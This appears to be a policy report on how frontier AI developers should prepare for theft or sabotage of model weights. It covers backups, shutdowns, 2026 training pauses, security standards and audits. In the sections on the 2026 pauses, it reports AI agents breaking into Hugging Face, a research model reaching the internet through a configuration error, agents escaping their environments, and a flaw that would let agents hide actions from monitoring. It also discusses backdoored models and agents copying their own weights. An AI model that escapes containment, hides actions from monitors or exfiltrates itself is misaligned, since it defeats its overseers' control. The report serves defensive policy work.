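If storage is this cheap, the main argument against keeping many copies is secrecy, since a thief needs only one. Suppose each storage site has an independent 1% chance per year of losing its copy, and a 1% chance of leaking it. With a second site, the chance of losing both copies in a year falls to 1 in 10,000, but the chance of a leak rises to about 2%. Five sites would raise the chance of a leak to nearly 5% and add very little protection against loss. Two or three well-guarded sites are probably enough.

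This calculation does not hold if the sites can fail together. Matsuoka warns that if an attacker's credentials also control the backups, the attacker can damage them or tamper with them so that the changes return when the developer restores from them. Five copies under one administrator's account are little better than one for recovery, but they still give a thief five places to steal the weights from.

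| Method | Effect on recovery | Effect on secrecy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline copies | They survive an attack on the network but can take a day or more to fetch and load | Nobody can copy them remotely | Someone can walk out with a drive, and staff have to update the copies by hand |
| Encrypted copies with split keys | Restoring waits until enough key holders are available | A stolen file is useless without enough shares of the key | Losing too many shares makes the backup unreadable |
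| Fewer sites | There are fewer copies to keep up to date, but also fewer spares | The developer has fewer places to guard, and to search after a breach | One fire or corrupt administrator may destroy everything |

Splitting a key means dividing it among several people so that, for example, any three of five can rebuild it. In a common method, the key is the height at which a secret parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each person receives one other point on the curve. Three points determine a parabola, but two are consistent with every possible key, so two dishonest holders learn nothing about it. If each holder has an independent 2% chance of losing a share in a given year, the chance of losing three or more, which would make the key unrecoverable, is about 1 in 13,000. If each share also has an independent 2% chance of being stolen, the chance that a thief collects enough to rebuild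 the key is the same. A single incident could affect several holders who share an office or a password manager, so the developer should spread the shares across places and teams.

A developer can also combine these methods. For released models and weekly checkpoints, it could keep two encrypted offline copies at separate sites, with a split key. Daily checkpoints have to stay online to be useful after a crash, but they can sit in write-once storage under a different group of administrators. The developer also needs to practice restoring backups, since an untested backup may be unreadable. Each practice creates another copy of the weights, so staff should use an isolated machine and erase the copy afterward.

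### When the safest step is to stop

If the newest model may have been sabotaged, the developer should shut it down in an orderly way and offer customers something safer, usually an older model. This works only if the older model wasn't sabotaged too. Both may contain the backdoor if the developer trained them from a common checkpoint after the tampering. The older model also needs servers that the intruder could not reach and enough chips to serve everyone who switches. A developer that otherwise deletes retired models for secrecy should keep at least one as a fallback.

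Anthropic had to make such a switch in June 2026, for legal reasons. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 barring foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It therefore disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running. Fable 5 returned on July 1, almost 19 days later, first on Anthropic's own platforms and then on outside cloud services.

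A developer that can restrict a model by type of customer may keep more of its service running. The June order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, which is another reason for an incident team to have a second model ready to read logs.

When a model stops, the developer should tell hospitals, public agencies and others that depend on it before they find out from an error message. The developer needs a list of customers whose work could injure people if it failed, with a telephone number for each that someone answers at night. In the first notice, the developer should give the details of any suspected sabotage, what substitute is available and when the next update will come. A hospital that uses a model to summarize patients' notes can have doctors read the notes themselves, but it may have to call in more staff.

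Customers also have to prepare. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* (2026) advises businesses to identify work they could move to another provider, to a smaller or earlier model, or to a process without AI. It also recommends contracts that set notice periods, duties to preserve evidence, and procedures for restricted service. Switching providers gives the most protection, because one compromise may affect several of a developer's models. It also takes the most work, because a prompt that works reliably on one model may fail on another.

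Stopping a model abruptly is more dangerous when it is running as an agent, because it may be halfway through a job, such as moving patient records between databases. A developer that still trusts the model can refuse new tasks and let short ones finish. If the developer suspects sabotage, it should stop the agent at once, save a record of what the agent has done, and ask a person to complete or reverse the job.

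### Obeying an order and keeping the evidence

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, and would require developers to preserve weights and telemetry, such as logs. The bill has not passed, but developers need a procedure either way, because the order to Anthropic shows that the government can already force a model offline at short notice.

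A lawyer on duty should first confirm the order by calling the agency on a number the company already has, because a forged order would be an easy way to take down a competitor's model. The person with authority to withdraw the model then records the time and stops new requests. Engineers save the memory of any server involved in the incident, move the weights into encrypted storage, and remove the servers' permission to load them. They should not delete anything, since investigators may need the weights and the developer may later get permission to use them again.

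Automatic deletion can destroy evidence even if everyone follows these instructions. Anthropic required customer data from Fable 5 to be available for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. If a developer with a 30-day limit shuts a model down for six weeks and doesn't suspend automatic deletion, every prompt from before the shutdown will be gone when the model returns.

When a developer is ordered to slow a model down, someone has to decide who gets the remaining capacity. Suppose the government halves a model's capacity, and hospitals and emergency services normally use 10% of it. If the developer serves them in full, everyone else's share falls from 90% to 40% of the original capacity, which is about 44% of their normal service. The developer should agree on these priorities in advance, before customers start asking for exceptions.

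A developer that thinks an order is mistaken can comply while contesting it. Anthropic did this, arguing that the same standard would essentially halt new releases if applied to the whole industry. It then spent two weeks working with officials and trained a filter that it says blocks the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases. Government researchers tested the filter. It also blocks more harmless requests than before, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers those instead. Complying during a dispute loses the developer revenue if its objection is right, but waiting until the dispute is settled may leave a dangerous model running.

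### What the 2026 pauses involved

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some training in 2026. Most of these pauses came after the companies' own models had misbehaved, and none followed a known theft or sabotage of weights. They are still the best public evidence of what it takes for a frontier developer to stop and restart training.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed each workload. It gave safety research priority when moving work to the new environments. Reinforcement learning on models intended for release stopped for two weeks. The largest run restarted on August 28, while some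 smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

Work on customer products continued during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Outside experts told Fortune that the investigation alone had probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing. OpenAI also estimates that its new monitoring, which continues after the restart, adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. A recovery budget should include such costs, because restoring the old setup would also restore its weaknesses.

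OpenAI had to stop training again on September 20, 23 days after restarting its largest run, because a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that teams of AI agents then tried to break out of the company's research environments and found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on October 1. The second pause suggests that the first repairs missed something, although better monitoring may have revealed an error that would previously have gone unnoticed.

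Outsiders have checked little of this. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organizations had not verified the fixes.

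A restart can also go wrong through ordinary human error. In April 2026, Anthropic froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and simulated computers that models train on, because it was producing them faster than it could check them. During the freeze, which lasted about a month, it found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use and required each repaired one to pass a new certification before it could be used in training. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so some flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

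A halt also takes up people's time. In a wider security effort that began the same month, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer. A developer with forty engineers could not make a similar shift without stopping nearly everything else, so it may need to arrange outside help in advance.

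### When to resume training and close the incident

Training can resume before the developer closes the incident. After a compromise of the weights, reasonable conditions for resuming would be:

- The team knows how the intruder got in, or has closed every route that the evidence leaves open.
- The developer has replaced all credentials, and has written evidence that the chosen checkpoint predates the tampering.
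- Staff have removed any poisoned data or altered code from the run.
- People who did not make the repairs have attacked the rebuilt environment, and have attacked it again after the team fixed what they found.
- Monitoring would now detect the same attack, and someone on duty at any hour can stop the run.
- An executive who is not responsible for the training schedule has approved the restart in writing.

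The developer should write these conditions before it needs them. When a run costing $2 million a day is idle, almost everyone in the company has a reason to call the repairs good enough. A fixed date alone is a poor substitute, since the work may not be finished by then. Anthropic combined a date with a condition when it postponed the first stage of training for its next model in November 2026. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, until January, and that the company will extend it if it is unsatisfied with progress on safety and security. Anthropic said no incident had prompted the delay, which probably made it easier to plan.

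Before closing the incident, the developer should send its final reports to governments and customers, store the evidence, and assign a person and a deadline to every remaining repair. It should also have monitored the restored systems for a set period, such as 90 days, without finding any sign of the intruder. If new evidence shows that the tampering began earlier than first thought, the developer has to reopen the incident and check whether its known-good copy can still be trusted.

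An incident is harder to close when weights are stolen, because the stolen copy still exists. The developer can finish its repairs and return to normal work, but someone should keep looking for the copy and warning the people it could harm. That work can reasonably end once a thief can do nothing with the stolen model that they couldn't do with an openly available one.

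## How the duty compares with existing security standards

Incident response was an established field long before anyone worried about model weights. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) traces NIST's guidance on it back to 1991. A developer that already follows general security standards has therefore done part of the work, and a law on weights could refer to those standards. How much of the duty they would cover depends on what each one requires and on how much a stolen or altered model differs from stolen or altered data.

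### The voluntary standards

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 lists results an organization should achieve, under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), better known as SP 800-61 Revision 3, rates each of these results as high, medium or low priority for incident response and adds recommendations to many of them.

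Much of this guidance suits model weights well. Nelson and colleagues recommend writing down who does what in an incident and giving those people enough authority to do it, for example with a policy that specifies which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment. They also recommend data inventories that list owners and locations, and coordination between the response plan and the plan for keeping services running. They give high priority to exercises and tested backups. They suggest preparing a procedure for redeploying the main login system, which a developer would need early in a recovery.

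The definition of an incident is also broad. It covers anything that, without lawful authority, "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. Theft or sabotage of weights qualifies as soon as it happens, even if no one has been hurt. California's clause on model weights is much narrower because it requires death or injury.

Revision 3 gives an inspector very little to measure. It recommends exercises without setting an interval, and it leaves reporting deadlines to applicable laws. Its use is voluntary, and companies can change its priorities to suit themselves. It also contains less practical detail than the 2012 version it replaced. Nelson and colleagues explain that techniques now change too often for one fixed publication to keep up. They add that recovery usually took a day or two in 2012 but now often takes weeks or months.

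SP 800-53 is NIST's catalog of security measures, called controls. Ee and colleagues say it contains 1,000 controls in 20 families. Federal agencies have to use the catalog, and some companies adopt it by choice or under a contract. Its incident-response family covers plans, training, tests, handling and reporting, and its contingency-planning family covers backups, alternative sites and restoration.

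Many of these controls contain blanks for the organization to fill in. One requires the organization to test its response capability at a frequency it chooses, and another requires restoration within a period it chooses. An agency might write "every six months" and "four hours", but a developer using the catalog voluntarily could write "every five years" and "90 days" and still satisfy the wording. FedRAMP, the US government's program for approving cloud services, deals with this problem by filling in many of the blanks itself.

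The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has three relevant standards, two of them published jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for managing information security, including controls on incidents, evidence and backups. ISO/IEC 27035 gives fuller guidance on handling incidents. ISO 22301 covers business continuity. It requires an organization to work out how long it can tolerate the loss of each activity, set its own times for resuming each one, and exercise its plans at intervals it chooses.

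A company can hire an accredited auditor to certify it against ISO/IEC 27001 or ISO 22301, so these standards can bring more outside scrutiny than NIST's. But a certificate covers only the part of the business the company chose to include. If a developer certifies its billing system but not the research cluster that holds its weights, the certificate is not evidence that the weights are covered by the standard's controls.

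### NIST's unfinished work on AI

An overlay adapts SP 800-53 to one type of system by selecting the relevant controls and adjusting them, which can include filling in their blanks. NIST is preparing overlays for AI, which are probably the closest thing to a future general standard for weights. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists model weights among the components to protect and proposes five overlays, including one for AI developers. The title changed in October 2026, after an executive order directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so readers may need to search for both terms to find these documents.

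The work is well behind schedule. NIST had aimed to issue a first public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. As of October 20, 2026, its project page had a concept paper and one annotated outline, dated January. The outline covers predictive AI (systems that forecast or classify) rather than the large language models that frontier developers sell. NIST (2026) plans to put the outline's contents into two later reports.

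The developer overlay matters most for weights. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) describes a plan to link SP 800-53 to existing guidance on secure AI development and to a draft on the misuse of powerful models. Ee and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that AI had no equivalent of SP 800-53 and recommended writing one. Three years later, NIST has not finished one for frontier developers, and the project page lists no draft of the developer overlay.

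NIST is also adapting its Cybersecurity Framework through a "Cyber AI Profile," which adds AI considerations without replacing any of the framework. NIST released a preliminary draft in December 2025 and planned a fuller public draft for 2026 (Collins, 2025, *NIST Releases Draft AI Cybersecurity Framework for Public Comment*). The profile is not binding, but Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators and plaintiffs could come to treat it as the benchmark for reasonable security.

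MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes NIST's plans to revise SP 800-61. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, which should include stolen and sabotaged weights. A possible Part B would cover misuse and malfunction. NIST may also extend its logging guidance to cover events in a model's lifecycle, the origin of its data, and forensic evidence. Sabotage investigators badly need those records, so this could be the most useful part of the plan.

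On October 16, 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a finished document on AI incidents, with ten voluntary practices for developers that train and test AI agents. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the practices include shutting down unwanted behavior, confirming containment before agents resume work, and notifying the government.

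These practices address a different problem from most thefts. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that they concern incidents caused by the AI system, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a system is the target. They would apply to an agent that copied its own weights without instruction, but not to an employee who copied the same files. They also treat the actions of a deliberately backdoored model as instructed, so they would largely exclude a sabotaged model that did what the saboteur wanted.

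MeriTalk reports that the AI Cyber Defense Act, introduced in Congress on October 22, 2026, would direct NIST to develop voluntary standards for protecting AI models. The bill focuses on distillation, in which no weight file leaves the developer. NIST would have to publish the standards within a year of establishing them, but the bill sets no deadline for developing them.

### Binding rules in other industries

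The US rule for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and toxins, 42 CFR 73.14, is short and unusually specific (eCFR, *Incident response*, text as of August 2026). Each laboratory must write a response plan based on a risk assessment of its own site and keep it where employees can read it. The plan must fully describe the response to theft, loss or release of a pathogen, to inventory discrepancies, and to security breaches, including breaches of information systems. It must also cover many other emergencies, from bomb threats to power cuts.

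The plan must set out lines of authority and give contact details for people such as the responsible official and the building's owner. Laboratories with the most dangerous agents must also plan for alarm failures and explain how they would report suspicious activity to law enforcement. All laboratories must review the plan and hold a drill or exercise at least once a year. Afterward, they must record how it tested the plan, what went wrong, what they corrected and who took part. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Drills and Exercises Guidance* describes the purpose of drills and exercises as finding flaws in the plan, and applies the same annual requirement to security and biosafety plans.

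NERC, the reliability body for the North American power grid, covers incident response and reporting in one standard, CIP-008, and recovery in another, CIP-009. Operators of important control systems must test their response and recovery plans at fixed intervals. They must also report some failed attacks. CIP-009 also requires a process for preserving data about the cause of an incident, so that restoring a system does not destroy the evidence.

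The European Union has a general directive, NIS2, for essential and important organizations, and a regulation, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), for finance. NIS2 treats an incident as significant if it has caused, or is capable of causing, serious disruption, loss or damage. This definition avoids the main weakness of the state AI laws, because a theft can count as significant months before it causes serious damage.

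DORA is more detailed about recovery. It requires financial firms to set recovery time and recovery point objectives for their functions. Firms that restore backups using their own systems must use systems physically and logically separate from the source systems. They must also check the integrity of recovered data. A developer restoring a sabotaged model needs the same separation.

US defense contractors that handle certain government information must apply security requirements from NIST, report cyber incidents to the Defense Department and preserve images of affected systems. The Securities and Exchange Commission's rule, as adopted in 2023, requires listed companies to tell investors about a cybersecurity incident once they decide it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Companies can leave out technical details that would get in the way of their response, and the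 Attorney General can delay disclosure for reasons of national security or public safety.

The table compares these texts on the tests that matter most for a weight-response duty. It also gives the event that starts any reporting deadline.

| Standard or rule | Written plan | Named threat cases | Required exercises and interval | Recovery targets | What starts the reporting deadline | Outside inspection |
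|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 and SP 800-61 Revision 3, voluntary | Recommended | No fixed list | Recommended, no interval | No fixed times | No deadline of their own | Optional |
| SP 800-53, binding on federal agencies | Yes | No fixed list | Yes, at an interval the organization sets | Yes, set by the organization | Suspicion of an incident; the organization sets the period | Depends on who imposes the controls |
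| ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 27035 and ISO 22301, voluntary | Yes | No fixed list | Yes under ISO 22301, at planned intervals | Yes under ISO 22301, set by the organization | No fixed deadline | Auditors, if the company seeks a certificate |
| NERC CIP-008 and CIP-009 | Yes, for response and recovery | Reportable incidents, including some attempts | Yes, at fixed intervals | No fixed times | The operator's finding that an event is reportable | Yes |
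| Pathogen rule, 42 CFR 73.14 | Yes | Theft, loss, release, inventory discrepancies, security breaches and others | Yes, at least once a year | None | Not set in this rule | Regulator receives the plan at registration, at renewal and on request |
| NIS2 | Policies on incidents and continuity | No fixed list | No interval in the directive | None in the directive | Awareness of a significant incident | Yes, by national authorities |
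| DORA | Yes | Tests must include cyberattacks | Yes, at fixed intervals | Yes, set by the firm | Awareness of the incident and its classification as major | Yes, by financial supervisors |
| US defense-contractor rules | Response capability | No fixed list | Tests, no fixed interval | None | Discovery | For some contracts |
| SEC disclosure rule | No | None | None | None | The company's finding that the incident is material | No routine inspection of plans |

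A deadline that starts when a company decides an incident is material gives the company some control over the timing. Suppose a developer's security team confirms a theft on a Monday, but the committee that judges materiality does not meet until the following Monday. A deadline that starts when the company becomes aware of the theft would begin a week earlier. The SEC limits this problem by requiring companies to decide without unreasonable delay, but they can still argue about what is reasonable. For weights, awareness is the better starting point because people outside the company may need a warning before anyone has estimated the financial loss.

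Some of these rules may already apply to part of a weight theft. NIS2 covers many cloud and data center providers, so a provider in Europe might have to report an intrusion on the servers that run a developer's model. That would partly fill the gap the US texts leave in covering hosting companies. A listed developer would probably have to disclose the theft of its main product, while a private one would not. The defense rules protect government information, so they would cover a model only if it contained or exposed such information, perhaps after training on it. DORA mainly covers banks and other financial firms, along with technology suppliers that European authorities consider critical to them.

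### What carries over to weights

A lawmaker could adapt the pathogen rule to weights with few changes. Theft, loss and release would become theft, sabotage and unauthorized disclosure. An inventory discrepancy could be a missing checkpoint, a hash that does not match the signed record, or an unrecorded copy. The plan for a failed alarm would cover the hours when monitoring of the weight servers is down, which a careful intruder may have caused. The annual drill and the record of its results could stay as they are.

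Stealing model weights is like stealing bacteria from a laboratory, because a thief can copy the weights, or grow more bacteria from a small sample, and leave the original in place. In both cases an inventory can look complete after the theft, so the response plan cannot depend on noticing that something is missing. The laboratory rule is much less useful for recovery, since it requires decontamination procedures but not backups, and sets no time limit for resuming work.

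Other rules cover some of what it lacks. DORA requires separate machines for restoring backups, and CIP-009 requires preserving evidence during restoration. Nelson and colleagues recommend contracts that make suppliers' responsibilities clear, including a supplier's authority to deactivate a service immediately during an incident. They note that a service provider may notice an attack sooner than its customers because it can compare events across all of them, but warn that the provider's privileged access creates a risk of its own. Both points apply to a cloud company that runs a frontier model.

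A developer could use the same incident commander, contact lists, protected logs and contract terms for a stolen model as for a stolen customer database. These measures require no new research, make up a large part of the preparation, and save the most time in the first few hours.

### What existing standards miss

Public notification rules were mostly developed for personal data. If an intruder copies a customer database, the company knows whom to notify because their names are in it. A stolen model contains no list of the people most at risk, who may be patients at a hospital that has never dealt with the developer. A model may have memorized some personal details, and Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* includes privacy harms among the risks of exposed weights. But notifying the people whose details were memorized would not help a hospital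 prepare for a cyberattack. Nelson and colleagues advise organizations to follow the notification laws that apply to them, so their guidance has the same gap.

Recovery standards are based on the assumption that restoring a system largely ends the harm. The Cybersecurity Framework defines recovery as the restoration of affected assets and operations. After a quiet theft of weights, there may be nothing to restore, so the developer would meet a four-hour recovery target without doing anything, even while the thief was still setting up the stolen copy. Nelson and colleagues describe backups as particularly important when an incident affects integrity or availability. They leave out confidentiality, which makes sense because a backup can't make a stolen file secret again.

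None of these standards provides a method for tracing a stolen model. They do recommend inventories, threat intelligence and decoys, which can show that someone took a file and sometimes who did it. Researchers have not solved the separate problem of recognizing the model later, as the attacks on fingerprints by Nasery and colleagues showed. A law could reasonably require a developer to prepare fingerprints, but it would be unfair to penalize the developer because one failed.

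The last gap concerns tampering during training. SP 800-53 includes checks for unauthorized changes to software and information, and the Cybersecurity Framework recommends verifying backups before using them. These checks compare a file with a trusted version, so, like signed hashes, they miss tampering that happened before that version was saved. Tests of the model's behavior are not reliable enough to catch this tampering, as the *AuditBench* results showed.

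Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, argues that frameworks such as SP 800-61 do not adequately cover cases where people cannot observe why an AI system made a decision or cannot control its abnormal behavior. Responders may not see how far an incident extends, and so may shut down much more than they need to. A developer that cannot tell which of its models a saboteur affected could easily have this problem.

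### Refer to standards or write new rules

A legislature could use incorporation by reference, requiring a response plan that complies with existing standards such as SP 800-61 and ISO/IEC 27001. This is quick and uses documents that auditors, insurers and cloud providers already know. It also reduces conflicts between rules, which matters to a developer that may have a defense contract, European partners and shareholders to report to. US defense-contractor rules rely on NIST's security requirements in this way.

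Recent events give this side some support. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) argues that the testing failures at OpenAI and Anthropic came from faulty test environments, not from models outsmarting their developers. He argues that cybersecurity standards several years old could have prevented these failures, and suggests that Congress could respond with an incident-reporting regime.

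OpenAI's configuration error in September 2026, and the warning signs it missed before the Hugging Face break-in, partly support his view. Nelson and colleagues recommend keeping an up-to-date picture of authorized network traffic, monitoring continuously for departures from expected activity, and setting criteria for escalating an incident, all of which would have been relevant. However, OpenAI's agents also found previously unknown flaws, which no checklist could have listed in advance. Several layers of defense might still have stopped the agents, but it is hard to be sure in hindsight.

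Thallam's argument is about preventing failures in test environments. Even if he is entirely right, the old standards may not be enough after someone has stolen or altered the weights. The failures also happened while the standards were available but voluntary, so they are a better argument for making basic security compulsory than for leaving weights out of the rules.

The argument for weight-specific rules starts with the gaps described above. Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services, in his abstract published by NIST, calls the traditional stages of response proven but argues that each needs rethinking when the target is a model or a training pipeline. In the report on its May 2026 workshop, quoted by MeriTalk, NIST warns that traditional response cycles "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. Nee likewise argues that weights need layers of protection beyond traditional software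 security.

Suppose a developer follows every recommendation in SP 800-61 and then learns that a complete copy of its newest model has been stolen. Its logs, contacts and clear lines of authority would help a great deal on the first day. By the second week, it would need to work out which software makers to warn, how to test what the model can do without safeguards, and whether a new service abroad is running its model. SP 800-61 would give it almost no help with these tasks.

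A standard can also change after a law refers to it. A statute that named Revision 2 of SP 800-61 would now point to a document that NIST has replaced. One that named the latest version would have switched in April 2025 from a practical handling guide to more general recommendations, without any legislator voting on the change. With ISO standards, people may also have to pay to read what the law requires, because ISO sells them.

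Writing specific rules now has risks. No theft from a frontier developer has been confirmed, so lawmakers would have to rely on exercises, laboratory tests and other kinds of incidents. They might require developers to keep checkpoints for 90 days and later learn that intruders typically stay hidden for nine months, which would leave a developer that followed the law without a clean copy. A detailed rule can also discourage a company from doing more than the minimum.

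The most sensible approach is probably to use existing standards for the common work, fill in their blanks, and add a short set of rules for weights. The law could refer to a dated version of SP 800-53 for plans, logs and backups, and require an exercise at least once a year, as the pathogen rule does. The added rules would require a developer to:

- keep signed records of checkpoints and of the data and code used to make them
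- keep checkpoints for longer than a period the regulator sets and reviews each year
- prepare fingerprints before a theft, and a procedure for testing a stolen model's dangerous abilities
- maintain a list of outside organizations to warn, based on what each model can do

These are duties to prepare, so an inspector could check them without waiting for an incident. They also don't require results that nobody can yet guarantee, such as finding every stolen copy. A regulator with power to set minimum requirements, like the one the FRONTIER Act would create, could update the duties without a new statute. If NIST finishes its overlay for developers, the regulator could replace its own versions with the parts that prove adequate.

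A combined rule could still produce conflicts. An ordinary continuity plan is designed to restore service quickly, but a suspected backdoor may justify keeping a model offline for weeks. The law should state that the weight-specific rule takes priority when the two conflict. Otherwise a developer could defend a hasty restart by citing the recovery target in its general plan.

Enforcement may also be lenient for a while. Uren (2026), in *Phew! Some Regulatory Relief for AI Hacks*, reports that the Trump administration's AI task force will encourage regulators to go easy on victims of AI-powered cyberattacks for at least 12 months. The task force said on November 13 that earlier standards for taking action "may be outdated" and that strict enforcement could discourage companies from reporting. Uren considers this reasonable in the short term because security settings that were appropriate last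 year may not be today, but he also wants policies that push organizations to adapt.

When model weights are stolen, leniency makes more sense for failures of prevention than for failures of response. A developer may have had good defenses that a new kind of attack defeated, and punishing it could make the next victim keep quiet. It has a much weaker excuse if it never rehearsed its response plan, or if it knew about the theft and told nobody.

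## Judging whether a developer has met the duty

An auditor has to find out whether a response plan is sound and whether staff can carry it out. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) calls these design effectiveness and operational effectiveness. It gives the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that was breached in 2017. Equifax had written risk registers and incident-handling policies, but it had not patched known flaws that the intruders then used. An audit of its documents alone could easily have missed the problem.

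### The evidence and how it can mislead

To assess incident response, Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors read policies, playbooks, incident logs and exercise results, interview the responders, and examine how the company contains a problem and rolls back a model. They have a company's own auditors in mind, but an outside auditor or a regulator would want much the same evidence.

| Evidence | What it can prove | How it can mislead |
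|---|---|---|
| Response plan | The developer has thought through the steps and named people with authority | Staff may never have read it, and the named people may have left |
| Exercise records | Staff made certain decisions and found certain gaps | Participants may have known the script, and nobody touched a real system |
| Timed drills | Staff can do one thing, such as cutting a server's connection, in a measured time | The developer may have chosen an easy hour or kept only its best result |
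| Restoration tests | The backup opens, its hash matches the record, and the model runs on clean machines | A backdoor may have been in the model before the developer hashed it |
| Access logs | Which accounts opened which files in the period covered | Entries may be missing, and a stolen account looks like its owner |
| Reports on past incidents | How staff performed under real pressure | A developer with poor monitoring finds few incidents to report |

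An auditor can quickly check a plan by picking an employee's account at random and asking the developer which copies of the weights it could open. A developer with a working inventory should be able to answer within about an hour. If the answer takes two days, the inventory is probably out of date.

An auditor can learn little about whether a theft took place from a sample of access logs. Suppose programs read weight files 20,000 times a day, or 7.3 million times a year, and ten of the year's reads were unauthorized. An auditor who examines 500 random reads has less than a 0.1% chance of seeing any of the ten. Testing the logging system is a better use of the time. If the auditor arranges 300 harmless reads and the system loses 1% of its entries at random, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of the 300 will be missing from the logs.

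Past incidents give the most realistic evidence of how quickly a developer responds. In July 2026, five and a half hours passed between an alert at OpenAI and the first move to stop its tests. An auditor could not have learned this from a playbook. But an incident reflects the procedures in place at the time, and OpenAI has since changed its procedures.

All of this evidence goes out of date. According to Gomez and colleagues, companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year, while the computing power used for training appears to double about every six months. They suggest auditing more often after a serious incident. If a developer tests restoration in January and moves its checkpoints to a new data center in March, it should also repeat the test then, because the January result came from machines it no longer uses.

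### Audits in Illinois and the FRONTIER Act

Illinois is the first state to require an outside audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that California and New York have no such rule. The details of the Illinois law below come from a pre-enactment text published by the Illinois General Assembly, which matches the law firm's summary of the signed act on the main points. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create two separate reviews.

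| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who undergoes it | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers, as the bill defines them | Very large frontier developers |
| Who does it | A competent third party | A competent third party | An independent verification organization with a federal license |
| How often | Every year from 2028 | Every year, starting a year after enactment | At least every six months, plus any extra reviews the Under Secretary orders |
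| Independence | Neither side has a financial interest in the other; payment cannot depend on the result | The same | Independence from the AI industry is a condition of the license |
| What the examiner judges | Compliance with the act's section on frameworks, which includes following the developer's own framework | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Whether the framework, governance, monitoring and risk mitigation are adequate |
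| Access | Necessary materials | Materials, records, staff and systems | Materials, records, staff and systems |
| Drill or restoration test | Not required | Not required | Not mentioned, but regulations could require one |

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) accurately describes the Illinois audit as a shift from self-reported documents to independent verification. But the auditor will mostly check whether the developer kept its own promises, so there will be little to check if the developer's framework is vague.

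The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have real power to carry out the framework. A conscientious auditor might ask to watch a drill, but the Illinois text guarantees access only to "materials". The FRONTIER Act's wording would make it easier for the auditor to insist on watching one.

The adequacy assessment is the only one of the three in which an examiner could find a developer's framework poor even if the developer followed it perfectly. But its standard concerns catastrophic risk, and the bill treats mitigation as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh that risk. An examiner could therefore excuse slow recovery of a very useful model. The bill lets the Under Secretary set the minimum requirements for assessments, which could include a timed restoration. The Under Secretary could also order an assessment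 after a critical safety incident, while the evidence is fresh.

In all three reviews, the developer hires its own examiner. Even when payment cannot depend on the result, an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The bill partly addresses this for licensed organizations. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an organization's license if models it had verified turned out to fall short, unless the organization had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. These organizations would also send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first.

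Illinois gives its officials less access. They can ask for the audit report, but the text appears to let the developer redact their copy to protect its own cybersecurity. A developer would especially want to redact evidence of a slow restoration or a gap in the logs.

The first audits may have little performance to examine, because both texts require audits and a framework starting on the same date. Developers that already have a framework in California will have older records, though. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that the 2028 start gives auditors about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

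### The European Commission's questions

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, and require corrective measures, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the office is adding 38 people and that the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations.

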